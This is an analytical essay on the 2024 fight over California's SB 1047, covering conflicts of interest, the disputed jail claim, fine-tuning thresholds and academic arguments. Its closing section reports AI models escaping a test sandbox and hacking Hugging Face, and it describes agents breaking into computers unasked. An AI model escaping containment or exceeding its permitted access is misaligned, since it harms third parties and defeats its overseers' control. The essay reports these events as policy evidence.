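Few people understand how to test advanced AI models, and many of them work for organizations that do it, so a legislator who wants expert advice can hardly avoid people with some stake in the subject. But disclosure would have been easy. At the June hearing, Wiener brought Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to answer technical questions. Wiener told the committee in one sentence that METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety testing, so its members could judge for themselves whether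 that mattered.

Gray Swan also did not say in its statement when Hendrycks would give up his shares, or whether he would sell them or hand them back. If he sold them at a good price, he would have kept whatever they had gained while he was campaigning. He also remained an adviser, so his reputation was still tied to some extent to the company's success, though most people would worry much less about that than about equity.

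### How people judged it afterward

After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible". As evidence, he wrote that Hendrycks had given up shares in an AI company, worth about $20 million, because "trolls" were using them to discredit his lobbying. In a footnote, Alexander conceded that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount" and explained that Hendrycks says he turned down $20 million in equity in xAI. Refusing that much money would be good evidence about a person's motives, but it is a separate event, and Alexander's only source for it is Hendrycks himself. Readers who skipped the footnote would think Hendrycks gave up far more over SB 1047 than he did.

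Some of Alexander's readers also rejected his interpretation. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one suggested that the supposed trolls might have been pointing out a real conflict. Another wrote that Hendrycks was "caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then divested. The dates give this second reader some support, since the company announced the divestment nine days after its launch and six days after the article. The timing shows that Hendrycks cared more about the bill, or about his reputation, than about the stake. Nobody can know whether he would have given it up without the complaints.

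Calling the critics trolls was unfair. Some certainly wanted to sink the bill, and many opponents had money at stake themselves, but the critics had identified a real financial interest, and Hendrycks gave it up. Alexander was less forgiving toward the other side. In the same post, he quoted a complaint that Fei-Fei Li's op-ed against the bill did not mention her own AI company.

The accusation seems to have lost some of its force over the summer. In August, the newsletter From the New World accused the bill's co-sponsor of serving billionaire donors but did not mention Gray Swan. Perhaps the divestment had worked or the donors made a better target, but one hostile newsletter isn't enough evidence to tell.

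The allegation came up again in November, when Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, covered the allegation and the divestment in one paragraph. She attributed the charge to critics and reported fairly that Hendrycks had said he would give up his stake. But she called him an investor in Gray Swan instead of its co-founder, and left out the company's denial that it would do audits. She also repeated the critics' claim that the bill would require companies to use auditing tools, when it actually required them to hire auditors, and she didn't mention the committee's part in that requirement. Elsewhere she stated as fact that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" the bill, which is more than the public evidence shows.

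Hendrycks told her that he had no equity in Scale AI or in any other company he advised. He said the new job paid $12 a year and xAI paid him $1.

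## Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the claim about jail

The venture investors who fought SB 1047 had far more money in AI than Hendrycks did. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. Y Combinator is a startup incubator that gives new companies money and advice in return for shares. Both began public campaigns against the bill in June 2024. Y Combinator told legislators that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of what they had built.

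### The campaign

The Assembly privacy committee approved the bill on June 18. The next day, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), a question-and-answer piece edited from Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, set out the firm's case against the bill. Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. He asked people to read the bill, phone their Assembly members and post their objections online.

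Y Combinator's letter to the chairs of the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees followed on June 21. More than 140 founders of AI startups signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, called it a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours. BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) later described his job as including "orchestrating a California pressure campaign" over the bill. Both descriptions may be fair, since founders can sincerely sign a letter that a professional organizes.

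In a July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) disputed the idea that the bill had come as a surprise. He wrote that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had contacted in 2023, before he introduced the bill, but acknowledged that Andreessen Horowitz had become involved later. He said he was still waiting for detailed suggestions from either firm. He also said the firms had misdescribed the bill in letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, among other places.

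On August 2 the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied with Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a fourteen-page letter that defended most of the firm's claims and added constitutional objections. That month NVCA (2024), a letter from the venture capital industry's trade association, argued that AI investment was bringing California jobs and tax revenue.

Both firms also hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant had embarrassed Newsom during the pandemic, to press the governor for a veto. Y Combinator had never formally lobbied in California before. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reported both hires in The American Prospect, crediting Fast Company for the news about Kinney. Hiring people close to the governor made sense because the bill was passing every vote in the legislature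 by wide margins.

### Who spoke for "little tech"

The investors said they spoke for "little tech", meaning startups rather than giants such as Google. But both firms had invested in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz also had a stake in Meta, whose board included the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill and would probably have had to comply with it. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, some of them open-source developers. About half the companies Y Combinator supported were working on AI.

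The firms did represent many small companies, but a startup's interests can differ from its investors'. A rule that burdened only OpenAI would help a small rival but hurt an investor with shares in both. Midha argued that the bill would instead favor large companies over startups, because companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape its definitions to suit themselves. He called this "blatant regulatory capture", which is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI to the bill.

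### What perjury would have required

The jail claim started from a real clause in the bill. The text in force on June 21, as printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, required a senior officer of the developer to certify compliance every year "under penalty of perjury". The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how they had verified compliance. Criminal liability therefore depended on what the officer signed, and a disaster caused by the model would not in itself have been a crime.

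To convict someone of perjury in California, prosecutors must show that the person willfully made a statement they knew was false. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener wrote in his July letter, and neither are harms from a model or wrong predictions about it. He pointed out that people sign under the same penalty when they file tax returns or apply for a driver's license. An officer who honestly reported that tests had found nothing dangerous would have committed no crime if the model later proved dangerous, though one who concealed a failed test might have. Y Combinator's sentence was false because failing to anticipate misuse does not involve knowingly making a false statement.

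Founders had less excuse for the mistake if they were working from the previous version. The June 5 text let developers certify a model as harmless before training it, and expressly excused a "good faith error" in that judgment if the developer reported it in time and stopped using the model. The legislature replaced that text on June 20, only the day before the letter appeared, removing both the certification option and the protection.

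California's penal code does treat an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a knowing lie. An officer who flatly swore that a model could never help anyone build a weapon might have been taking a real legal risk. But the bill called for an assessment of risk, and a competent lawyer would have told the officer to say what the company had tested and what remained uncertain.

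Andreessen Horowitz's version of the claim was partly right. The introduction to Midha's interview warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state could mean jail for perjury, which was true of deliberate misrepresentation. Later in the interview, however, Midha made the same mistake as Y Combinator when he spoke of criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad" and said that no rational founder would "risk jail time" under such a law.

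In August, Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct" and moved to a better argument. He wrote that officers would be swearing to inherently imprecise judgments, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a terrible but unlikely outcome. Their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, and the state would receive long documents with little useful information. He cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much.

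Another worry was that after a disaster, a prosecutor might charge whoever had signed the certificate, even on a weak case. Only the Attorney General could bring civil actions under the bill, but in California elected county district attorneys usually prosecute perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, mentions the fear of an "ambitious prosecutor" but adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. The officer would probably have won, though an investigation can ruin a year of someone's life. Y Combinator would have been right to say that a dishonest certificate could lead to jail and that an honest one might still attract an overzealous prosecutor.

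The August amendments removed the perjury clause. The final text required a signed statement of compliance instead, and according to Brookings, anyone who lied in it would have faced the civil liability that California already imposes for false statements in documents submitted to the government. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference, but it left the jail claim with no basis in the bill.

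### Which developers the bill covered

The claim that the bill would burden startups is harder to judge because the rules for fine-tuning changed twice during the summer. The table matches each claim with the bill's text at the time, using the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

| Text of | Claim made while it was in force | When a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model |
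|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Midha's interview, June 19 | No special rule; fine-tuning with over 25% of the original's computing power made it a separate model, subject to the ordinary thresholds |
| June 20 | Y Combinator's letter, June 21 | 3 × 10^25 operations or more, at any cost |
| July 3 | Andreessen Horowitz's legal letter, August 2 | The same |
| August 22 (final) | | 3 × 10^25 operations or more, costing over $10 million |

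When Midha spoke, the bill's June 5 text defined a covered model as one trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", at a cost that "would exceed one hundred million dollars". He argued that algorithms were becoming more efficient, so much smaller models would soon match the abilities of a 10^26 model, and the threshold "would quickly expand" to cover them. Under that text the opposite is true, because a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models as smaller models become as capable as large ones. His argument did fit the previous version, which also covered any model expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024, but Wiener had deleted that clause two weeks before Midha spoke.

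Midha also said that nobody knew what counted toward the $100 million, and asked whether it included salaries and data. But under the bill's text, only computing power counted, at average cloud prices. He also reasonably asked whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model must include the cost of the original, which the June 5 text didn't settle.

The June 20 amendments settled this by setting a computing threshold for fine-tuning, but they created a new problem because they set no minimum cost. Orrick (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the same rule in the July version. Wiener wrote in July that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", and Ramaswamy answered that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". Ramaswamy was right about the missing minimum. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then the fine-tuning threshold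 of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million to reach, which few startups would spend on adapting one model. But if prices fell to a tenth of that level, the same work would cost $3 million, and a moderately successful startup could have become a regulated developer by fine-tuning someone else's very large model.

Ramaswamy then went further, writing that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. This was wrong, because the bill defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the threshold. He relied on the lack of a minimum for "covered model derivatives", which, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained, included copies with smaller amounts of fine-tuning. But the duties for derivatives fell on the original developer. A startup that adapted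 a model from Meta would have added to Meta's responsibilities but would not have had to write its own safety protocol. Brookings rightly accused Andreessen Horowitz of misreading the definition of "developer", but quoted the sentence about training costs, which was more defensible than this one.

Some of his other evidence was weaker. He named three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of models the law covered would at least triple within a year. None of the three qualified, because the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model already above 10^26. The privacy committee thought in June that no existing model was close to qualifying, and if it was right, the number he expected to triple was zero. He also compared the bill to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would catch today's smartphones.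 Those controls were based on a machine's speed, while SB 1047 was based on the total number of operations used in training. An iPhone 14, at the speed he gave for it, would need about 200,000 years to do 10^26 operations.

Ramaswamy found a weakness in the claim that startups were exempt, since the bill had no exemption for startups as such. He wrote that many AI startups, including several in his firm's portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Raising that much is different from spending it on the computing power for one model, but a few startups did hope to train models that would cost that much. He also used "startup" broadly, citing an article about how OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year to show that well-funded AI startups have little left for lawyers. If OpenAI is a startup, then the bill covered startups, though few people think of OpenAI as "little tech".

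He also complained that the proposed Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds starting in 2027 without any "guardrails". The privacy committee had added some, requiring the thresholds to reflect scientific evidence and international standards and barring the division from changing the $100 million minimum, although there was no minimum for fine-tuning.

The August amendments closed this gap with the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. No published evidence shows whether Ramaswamy's letter prompted the change, but the change came within two weeks of the letter and addressed his best point.

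### The opponents' better arguments

Opponents of the bill had better arguments than these two claims. Midha mainly argued that the law should "target misuses, not models". He compared the computing power used in training to the steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do. Ramaswamy added that federal law already prohibits building biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks. Laws against misuse keep working when the technology changes, and they don't burden harmless developers. But they work mainly by threatening punishment, which may not deter someone willing to kill thousands of people. The company that trained the model may also be the only one able to discover beforehand that it would help such a person. Midha also wanted "zero liability at the model layer", which is considerably less than developers face under existing law.

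The complaint about liability for other people's actions was stronger. Midha compared it to blaming carmakers for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. The best support for the complaint came from the privacy committee, which supported the bill. Its June analysis noted that the original developer would remain responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made it a covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and a statement by OpenAI that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. The committee proposed letting the state adjust the threshold later.

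Wiener replied that people could already sue developers under ordinary negligence law, whatever the size of the model. Ramaswamy answered that courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss where the parties have a contract. That rule would do little to protect developers here, since critical harms mostly involve deaths or physical damage, often to people who have no contract with the developer. Ramaswamy's stronger point was that the bill added remedies beyond ordinary negligence law, such as penalties based on training costs and court orders to delete a model. Wiener also understated the bill's reach when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. Even without one, the bill's text at the time allowed court orders against an imminent threat to public safety.

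The liability argument mattered to startups even if the bill never applied to them, because many build on models whose weights companies such as Meta publish for free. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, opponents answered the point about the $100 million threshold by saying that developers would stop publishing models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. Founders could therefore accept everything Wiener said about thresholds and still worry about losing their supply of free models. Brookings gave some reason to take this worry seriously. People can strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model with such weak safeguards was unreasonable. Whether that would be a bad result depends on how dangerous such models turn out to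 be.

Investors also disliked not knowing what the law would mean, and the privacy committee itself had written that "the devil will be in the details". The June text said only that "reasonable assurance" was not full or practical certainty, as Ramaswamy complained, and courts might have taken years to define it. He added that a startup could lose access to a model it relied on if the Attorney General got it shut down.

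The threat that companies would leave California was less convincing. Ramaswamy was right that the bill's text did not limit it to companies doing business in the state, although Wiener had said it did. But Ramaswamy's claim that developers could escape the bill by moving away is hard to reconcile with his claim that it would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea of an exodus was "complete nonsense".

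### How people received the claims

Politico reported Y Combinator's jail claim and Wiener's denial together on the first morning, and noted that people had already "parroted" the argument across the internet. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quoted the sentence from the letter. The Markup traced the claim to the perjury clause and explained that the clause punished lying. Geek News Central, a small technology blog, quoted the jail passage in *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) and wondered why the incubator was so upset about safety rules.

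The harshest coverage came in August. *Lies and deception*, which Lovely wrote with another journalist, called the jail claim "flatly untrue" and accused Andreessen Horowitz of "outright lies" elsewhere in its campaign. The article also faulted the firm for warning of criminal liability without explaining that only people who lied to the government would face it. That was a little unfair, because the introduction to Midha's interview did connect jail with misrepresentation. Lovely also wrote the American Prospect piece, so the two articles are not independent.

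Most legislators seem to have been unpersuaded. The privacy committee had already complained on June 18 of "misconception" about the bill and called its requirements "not onerous". Eleven days after receiving the founders' letter, the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 1. Still, the perjury clause was gone by the end of August, so opponents got the change they wanted even though their description of the clause was wrong.

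Founders were the most likely to believe the claims, since many had publicly endorsed them. Nobody seems to have surveyed them, and some had other reasons to object. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, told Goldman that he did not want "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". Wiener visited Y Combinator in July to answer questions and said he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice admitted to Goldman that he hadn't expected such a large counter-offensive. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill closely, told BNN Bloomberg that Y Combinator's campaign was particularly influential.

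### Corrections and later fights

Y Combinator doesn't appear to have corrected the jail sentence or defended it in public. Andreessen Horowitz defended its own wording in the August letter, and Midha's interview stayed on its website without a correction, though Ramaswamy had conceded the main legal point. Lovely reports that Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, had earlier retracted a claim, made in a 2023 letter to President Biden, that researchers had "resolved" the problem that AI models are black boxes. In December 2024, after the veto, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*).

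The jail claim does not seem to have resurfaced in the fights of 2025 and 2026. It would have had little basis in SB 53, Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, which relied on civil penalties and placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument about small companies did return. American Innovators Network's *Protecting California’s Little Tech Innovators*, a later campaign page, warns that startups lack the lawyers and lobbyists to deal with new rules and that "Little Tech is the first to feel the impact" of vague ones. The page addresses California bills in general, so its warning can't be checked against a particular bill's definitions.

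## University researchers and the dispute over catastrophic risk

University researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Legislators could reasonably have trusted them more than investors or lobbyists, because professors understand the technology and often have less money at stake. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. At the University of California, Berkeley, Stuart Russell supported it, while Ion Stoica and at least three of his colleagues opposed it.

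### The letters and articles

Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill on the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February. In the announcement from Wiener's office, Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio called the bill a major step toward what he had already recommended to legislators. Most of the academic argument came in the ten days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted on August 15.

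Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", opened the dispute on August 6 with a Fortune op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and damage the open-source community. She worried especially about universities, which depend on the models that companies publish, and objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on different legislation.

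The next day, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses, and shared their letter with TIME. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that developers would need no license or government permission and would assess their own risks. On August 15, Bengio answered Li in Fortune with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He agreed with her that federal rules would be better, but thought Congress was too gridlocked to write any.

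Faculty and students from the University of California joined the opposition in the same period. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that the signatories of their letter came from seven of the university's campuses, along with junior researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They wrote that the bill would do broad damage "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". The group was fairly small. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a compilation by an opponent of the bill, counts 43 academics in California, 21 elsewhere and six people from industry. Although they wrote "as students and faculty of the University of California", more than a third were not California academics. In a separate letter, Caltech staff and alumni complained of "burdensome and unrealistic regulations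 on AI development".

After the legislature passed the bill, Stoica put his name at the top of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom with 228 signatures by mid-September. Only nine signed as professors. Most of the others were startup founders, engineers and investors, and at least four people appear twice. Stoica had also told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers did take the lead in open models in 2025, but the bill cannot have been the cause, because Newsom had vetoed it.

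Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a September 9 statement supporting the bill, signed by Hinton and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. The week before, a group of academics that included Lessig had called the bill a "solid step forward" but admitted that it did not address every risk.

Other researchers attacked the idea of catastrophic risk itself. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement had alarmed Washington with a "dystopian science-fiction scenario" that had little basis in reality. He preferred laws against specific abuses, such as deepfake pornography. LeCun said that policymakers should not listen to "fringe AI doomers", although that group included both people who had shared the Turing Award with him.

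Very few academics offered to explain the arguments on both sides. UC Law San Francisco's *Unpacking California's AI Safety Legislation* (2024) offered journalists experts who could discuss the bill's risks and benefits, a role close to Pielke's idea of an honest broker. But it was published on September 4, after the legislature had finished voting.

### What supporters feared

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office listed the dangers the bill was meant to prevent as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime".

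The fear about weapons was mainly that AI models would give practical help. Much of the basic science of biological and chemical weapons is already public, but people without training usually fail at the details. A model that answers follow-up questions and spots mistakes could help them succeed. That is why the bill excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

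Cyberattacks raise a similar worry. A model that is good at programming can search software for flaws and write code to exploit them, so a single attacker could do the work of a skilled team. An attack on a power grid or water system could kill people.

AI companies were starting to build agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. The four professors warned that the other dangers would grow as agents became able to "take significant actions without human direction". "Automated crime" would not require a human criminal, because an agent could break into a computer to help it finish a task, even if nobody had asked it to break in.

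Supporters published little direct evidence for these fears in 2024. The four professors called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, but they relied on their standing as experts and cited no experiment. Wiener's February announcement cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers reported substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting hold of AI, but the survey measured only how worried researchers were. Bengio gave one example of harm already happening, an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The example showed that a developer cannot take back a model after publishing it, but the bill did not cover that kind of harm. The company employees probably had the best view of unreleased models, yet they wrote only that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks".

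The professors also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies "should have no issue" with being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because companies have to pay for lawyers, tests and audits whether or not the danger is real. Their better argument was that being unprepared would be irresponsible if the dangers turned out to be real.

### The reply that the harms were speculative

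Opponents emphasized this lack of evidence. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade associations and advocacy groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wrote that no outsider had ever misused a large AI model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but it proved little about the future models the bill targeted, which would be more powerful than any in use at the time.

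They also quoted a research summary on a science news site, which said that large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were right, it would not answer the fears about weapons and hacking, which concern people deliberately using a model to help them cause harm. To show that academics opposed the bill, the groups cited the Context Fund's compilation, although the Context Fund was one of the eight groups.

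The University of California signatories raised a more serious objection when they criticized the "unscientific nature" of predicting AI risks and assessing models' capabilities, because the bill relied heavily on tests. In August, House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Assembly speaker that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". If nobody can reliably measure whether a model is dangerous, a duty to test it may mostly produce paperwork. Bengio thought the bill would encourage companies to do the missing research. Both views could have been right if tests were poor in the early years and improved later.

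Several academics wanted the state to regulate what people do with AI instead of how companies develop it. "Regulate use cases," wrote Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto letter. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument. That approach is harder to apply to AI agents, because if an agent commits a crime nobody asked for, there may be no guilty user.

### "Every possible use"

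Li correctly wrote that it was impossible for developers to "predict every possible use of their model", but the bill did not require them to. The version current when she wrote required "reasonable assurance", but not "full certainty or practical certainty", that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to consider a short list of disasters and could release a model while some doubt remained. Li also applied the point to "budding coders and entrepreneurs", almost none of whom would ever have trained a model that cost more than $100 million.

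Brookings found similar claims throughout the opposition. The Caltech researchers called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible" to reach. In an article praising Li's op-ed, CalChamber went further than she had, writing that developers would be liable for failing to "foresee and block any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm. Brookings thought this misreading probably contributed to the removal of the phrase "reasonable assurance" in August. The final standard, reasonable care, did not require certainty either.

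The critics were worried about a real problem. The bill would have required developers to allow for what other people might do to a model after its release, and even good tests miss some of what a model can do. After a disaster, a jury that already knew exactly what had gone wrong would have decided whether the developer had tested enough. Li could have made that argument without exaggerating the bill.

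### The shutdown duty and open release

Li's other main claim was that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above a certain threshold, which would "devastate the open-source community". An amendment gave part of this claim some basis in the text.

According to Brookings, versions of the bill before June 20 clearly limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. The June 20 amendments applied that limit only to derivatives, not to "a covered model". The duty therefore did not cover a downloaded copy that counted as a derivative, but it arguably covered one that counted simply as "a covered model", which would in effect have banned open release.

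That was the wording when Li published her op-ed on August 6, so her statement that all models above the threshold needed a kill switch was a possible reading, though not the best one. Her conclusions went well beyond that reading. She warned that developers would fear that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted", but the duty fell on the company that had trained the model, which could not delete developers' copies. She also thought the switch would harm students who study open models, but the Assembly privacy committee believed that no existing model was close to the thresholds. Li conceded that academic models fell below them too, and predicted that the bill would cover universities only if they received far more money.

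Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, wrote that Li had falsely claimed the switch would destroy open-source AI. It would be fairer to call her claim exaggerated, given the bill's wording on August 6. Bengio was a little too confident on August 15, when he wrote that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control and that this exception was "explicitly designed" to help open-source developers. That was the intention, but the wording did not yet guarantee it.

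The August amendments also added "controlled by a developer" to "a covered model", which removed the ambiguity. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported that Wiener argued such changes reflected the open-source community's concerns. After the amendments, nobody could reasonably say that the shutdown duty would end open release.

The duty to take reasonable care was a more plausible threat to open models than the shutdown clause, since users can easily remove the models' safeguards. Bengio admitted that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who signed the veto letter, expected the bill to "kill open-source development". Lessig expected it to make open models safer and therefore more popular. The veto left both predictions untested, but both depend on how courts would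 have treated a company that published a dangerous model.

### What readers learned about the researchers' interests

Li had founded World Labs, an AI startup. Lovely reports that the company was worth a billion dollars and that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm leading the campaign against the bill, had invested in it. He adds that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who relied on Li's op-ed mentioned this. The table compares her case with those of other researchers.

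| Researcher | Position | How the op-ed or letter described them | Relevant connection | Disclosed there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Computer scientist, "Godmother of AI" | Founder of World Labs | No |
| Ion Stoica | Against | Professor, UC Berkeley | Co-founder of Databricks, an AI company | No |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Professor, New York University | Chief AI scientist at Meta | No |
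| Yoshua Bengio | For | Professor and research director | Wiener's office helped arrange his op-ed | Yes, at the end |
| Stuart Russell | For | Professor and director of an AI safety center | Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Center for AI Safety, had given his center millions of dollars | Only his post |

Li's omission mattered most because so many people treated her as a neutral academic. Lovely reports that eight members of Congress prominently cited her op-ed in a letter against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also cited it and called Li "California's top AI academic". When Fortune (2024) covered their opposition in late August, it introduced Li as a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher. CalChamber mentioned only her academic posts. The Markup mentioned only those and her past job at Google, although it disclosed Stoica's role at Databricks.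 Almost eight weeks after publishing the op-ed, Fortune (2024) reported in its coverage of the veto that World Labs had raised $230 million.

It's unclear how much World Labs influenced Li's position. SB 1047 would have placed duties on the company only if it had trained a very expensive model. Her concern for universities was also to be expected, since she helped run an AI institute at Stanford. But an investor in World Labs was campaigning against the bill, and she used the investors' phrase "little tech" for those she said it would hurt. Twelve days before her op-ed appeared, Hendrycks had agreed to give up his stake in Gray Swan after critics complained. Li would only have needed to mention her company in the op-ed.

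LeCun's omission was less likely to mislead anyone, because Newsom's staff surely knew that he worked for Meta. Ng's business interests were also easy to discover. The Context Fund, which was on his side, listed several companies he had founded, including AI Fund.

Supporters disclosed somewhat more. Fortune disclosed in a note below Bengio's article that Wiener's office had facilitated the piece, though many readers would not have read that far. But the four professors did not mention that a foundation with strong views on AI risk had funded Russell's center.

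### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The four professors predicted that rejecting the bill's basic measures would be a mistake, and that this would be "even more evident within a year", once more capable models appeared. By June 2025 they had some unexpected support from a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto, with Li as one of its leaders. Senator Scott Wiener's office, promoting his next AI bill, quoted the group's finding that companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

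In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not shown that the model could. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Opponents could no longer call AI-assisted hacking theoretical, although this campaign did not damage critical infrastructure.

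Bengio also became more careful about what the evidence could prove. A California Assembly analysis of Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, quoted the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. The report warned that early safety rules based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. In 2024 he and his co-signatories had written as issue advocates and had not mentioned that early rules might be ineffective or unnecessary.

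The strongest evidence came in July 2026. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data for AI developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

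This was much closer to the "automated crime" that supporters had feared, and it happened less than two years after opponents had called the bill's harms theoretical. It is also a serious problem for the argument that the state should regulate only misuse. OpenAI had not released the models and no customer had misused them, so a law aimed at bad users would have had nobody to punish.

Still, the hack fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm, and it provides no evidence about biological weapons. It shows that agents can escape and commit a break-in, which makes a worse incident easier to imagine but does not show how likely one is.

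It is also uncertain what SB 1047 would have changed. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill, and he has a good case on reporting. The final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to report a covered model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if the episode demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack met that last condition, but it would have had to decide within 72 hours. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

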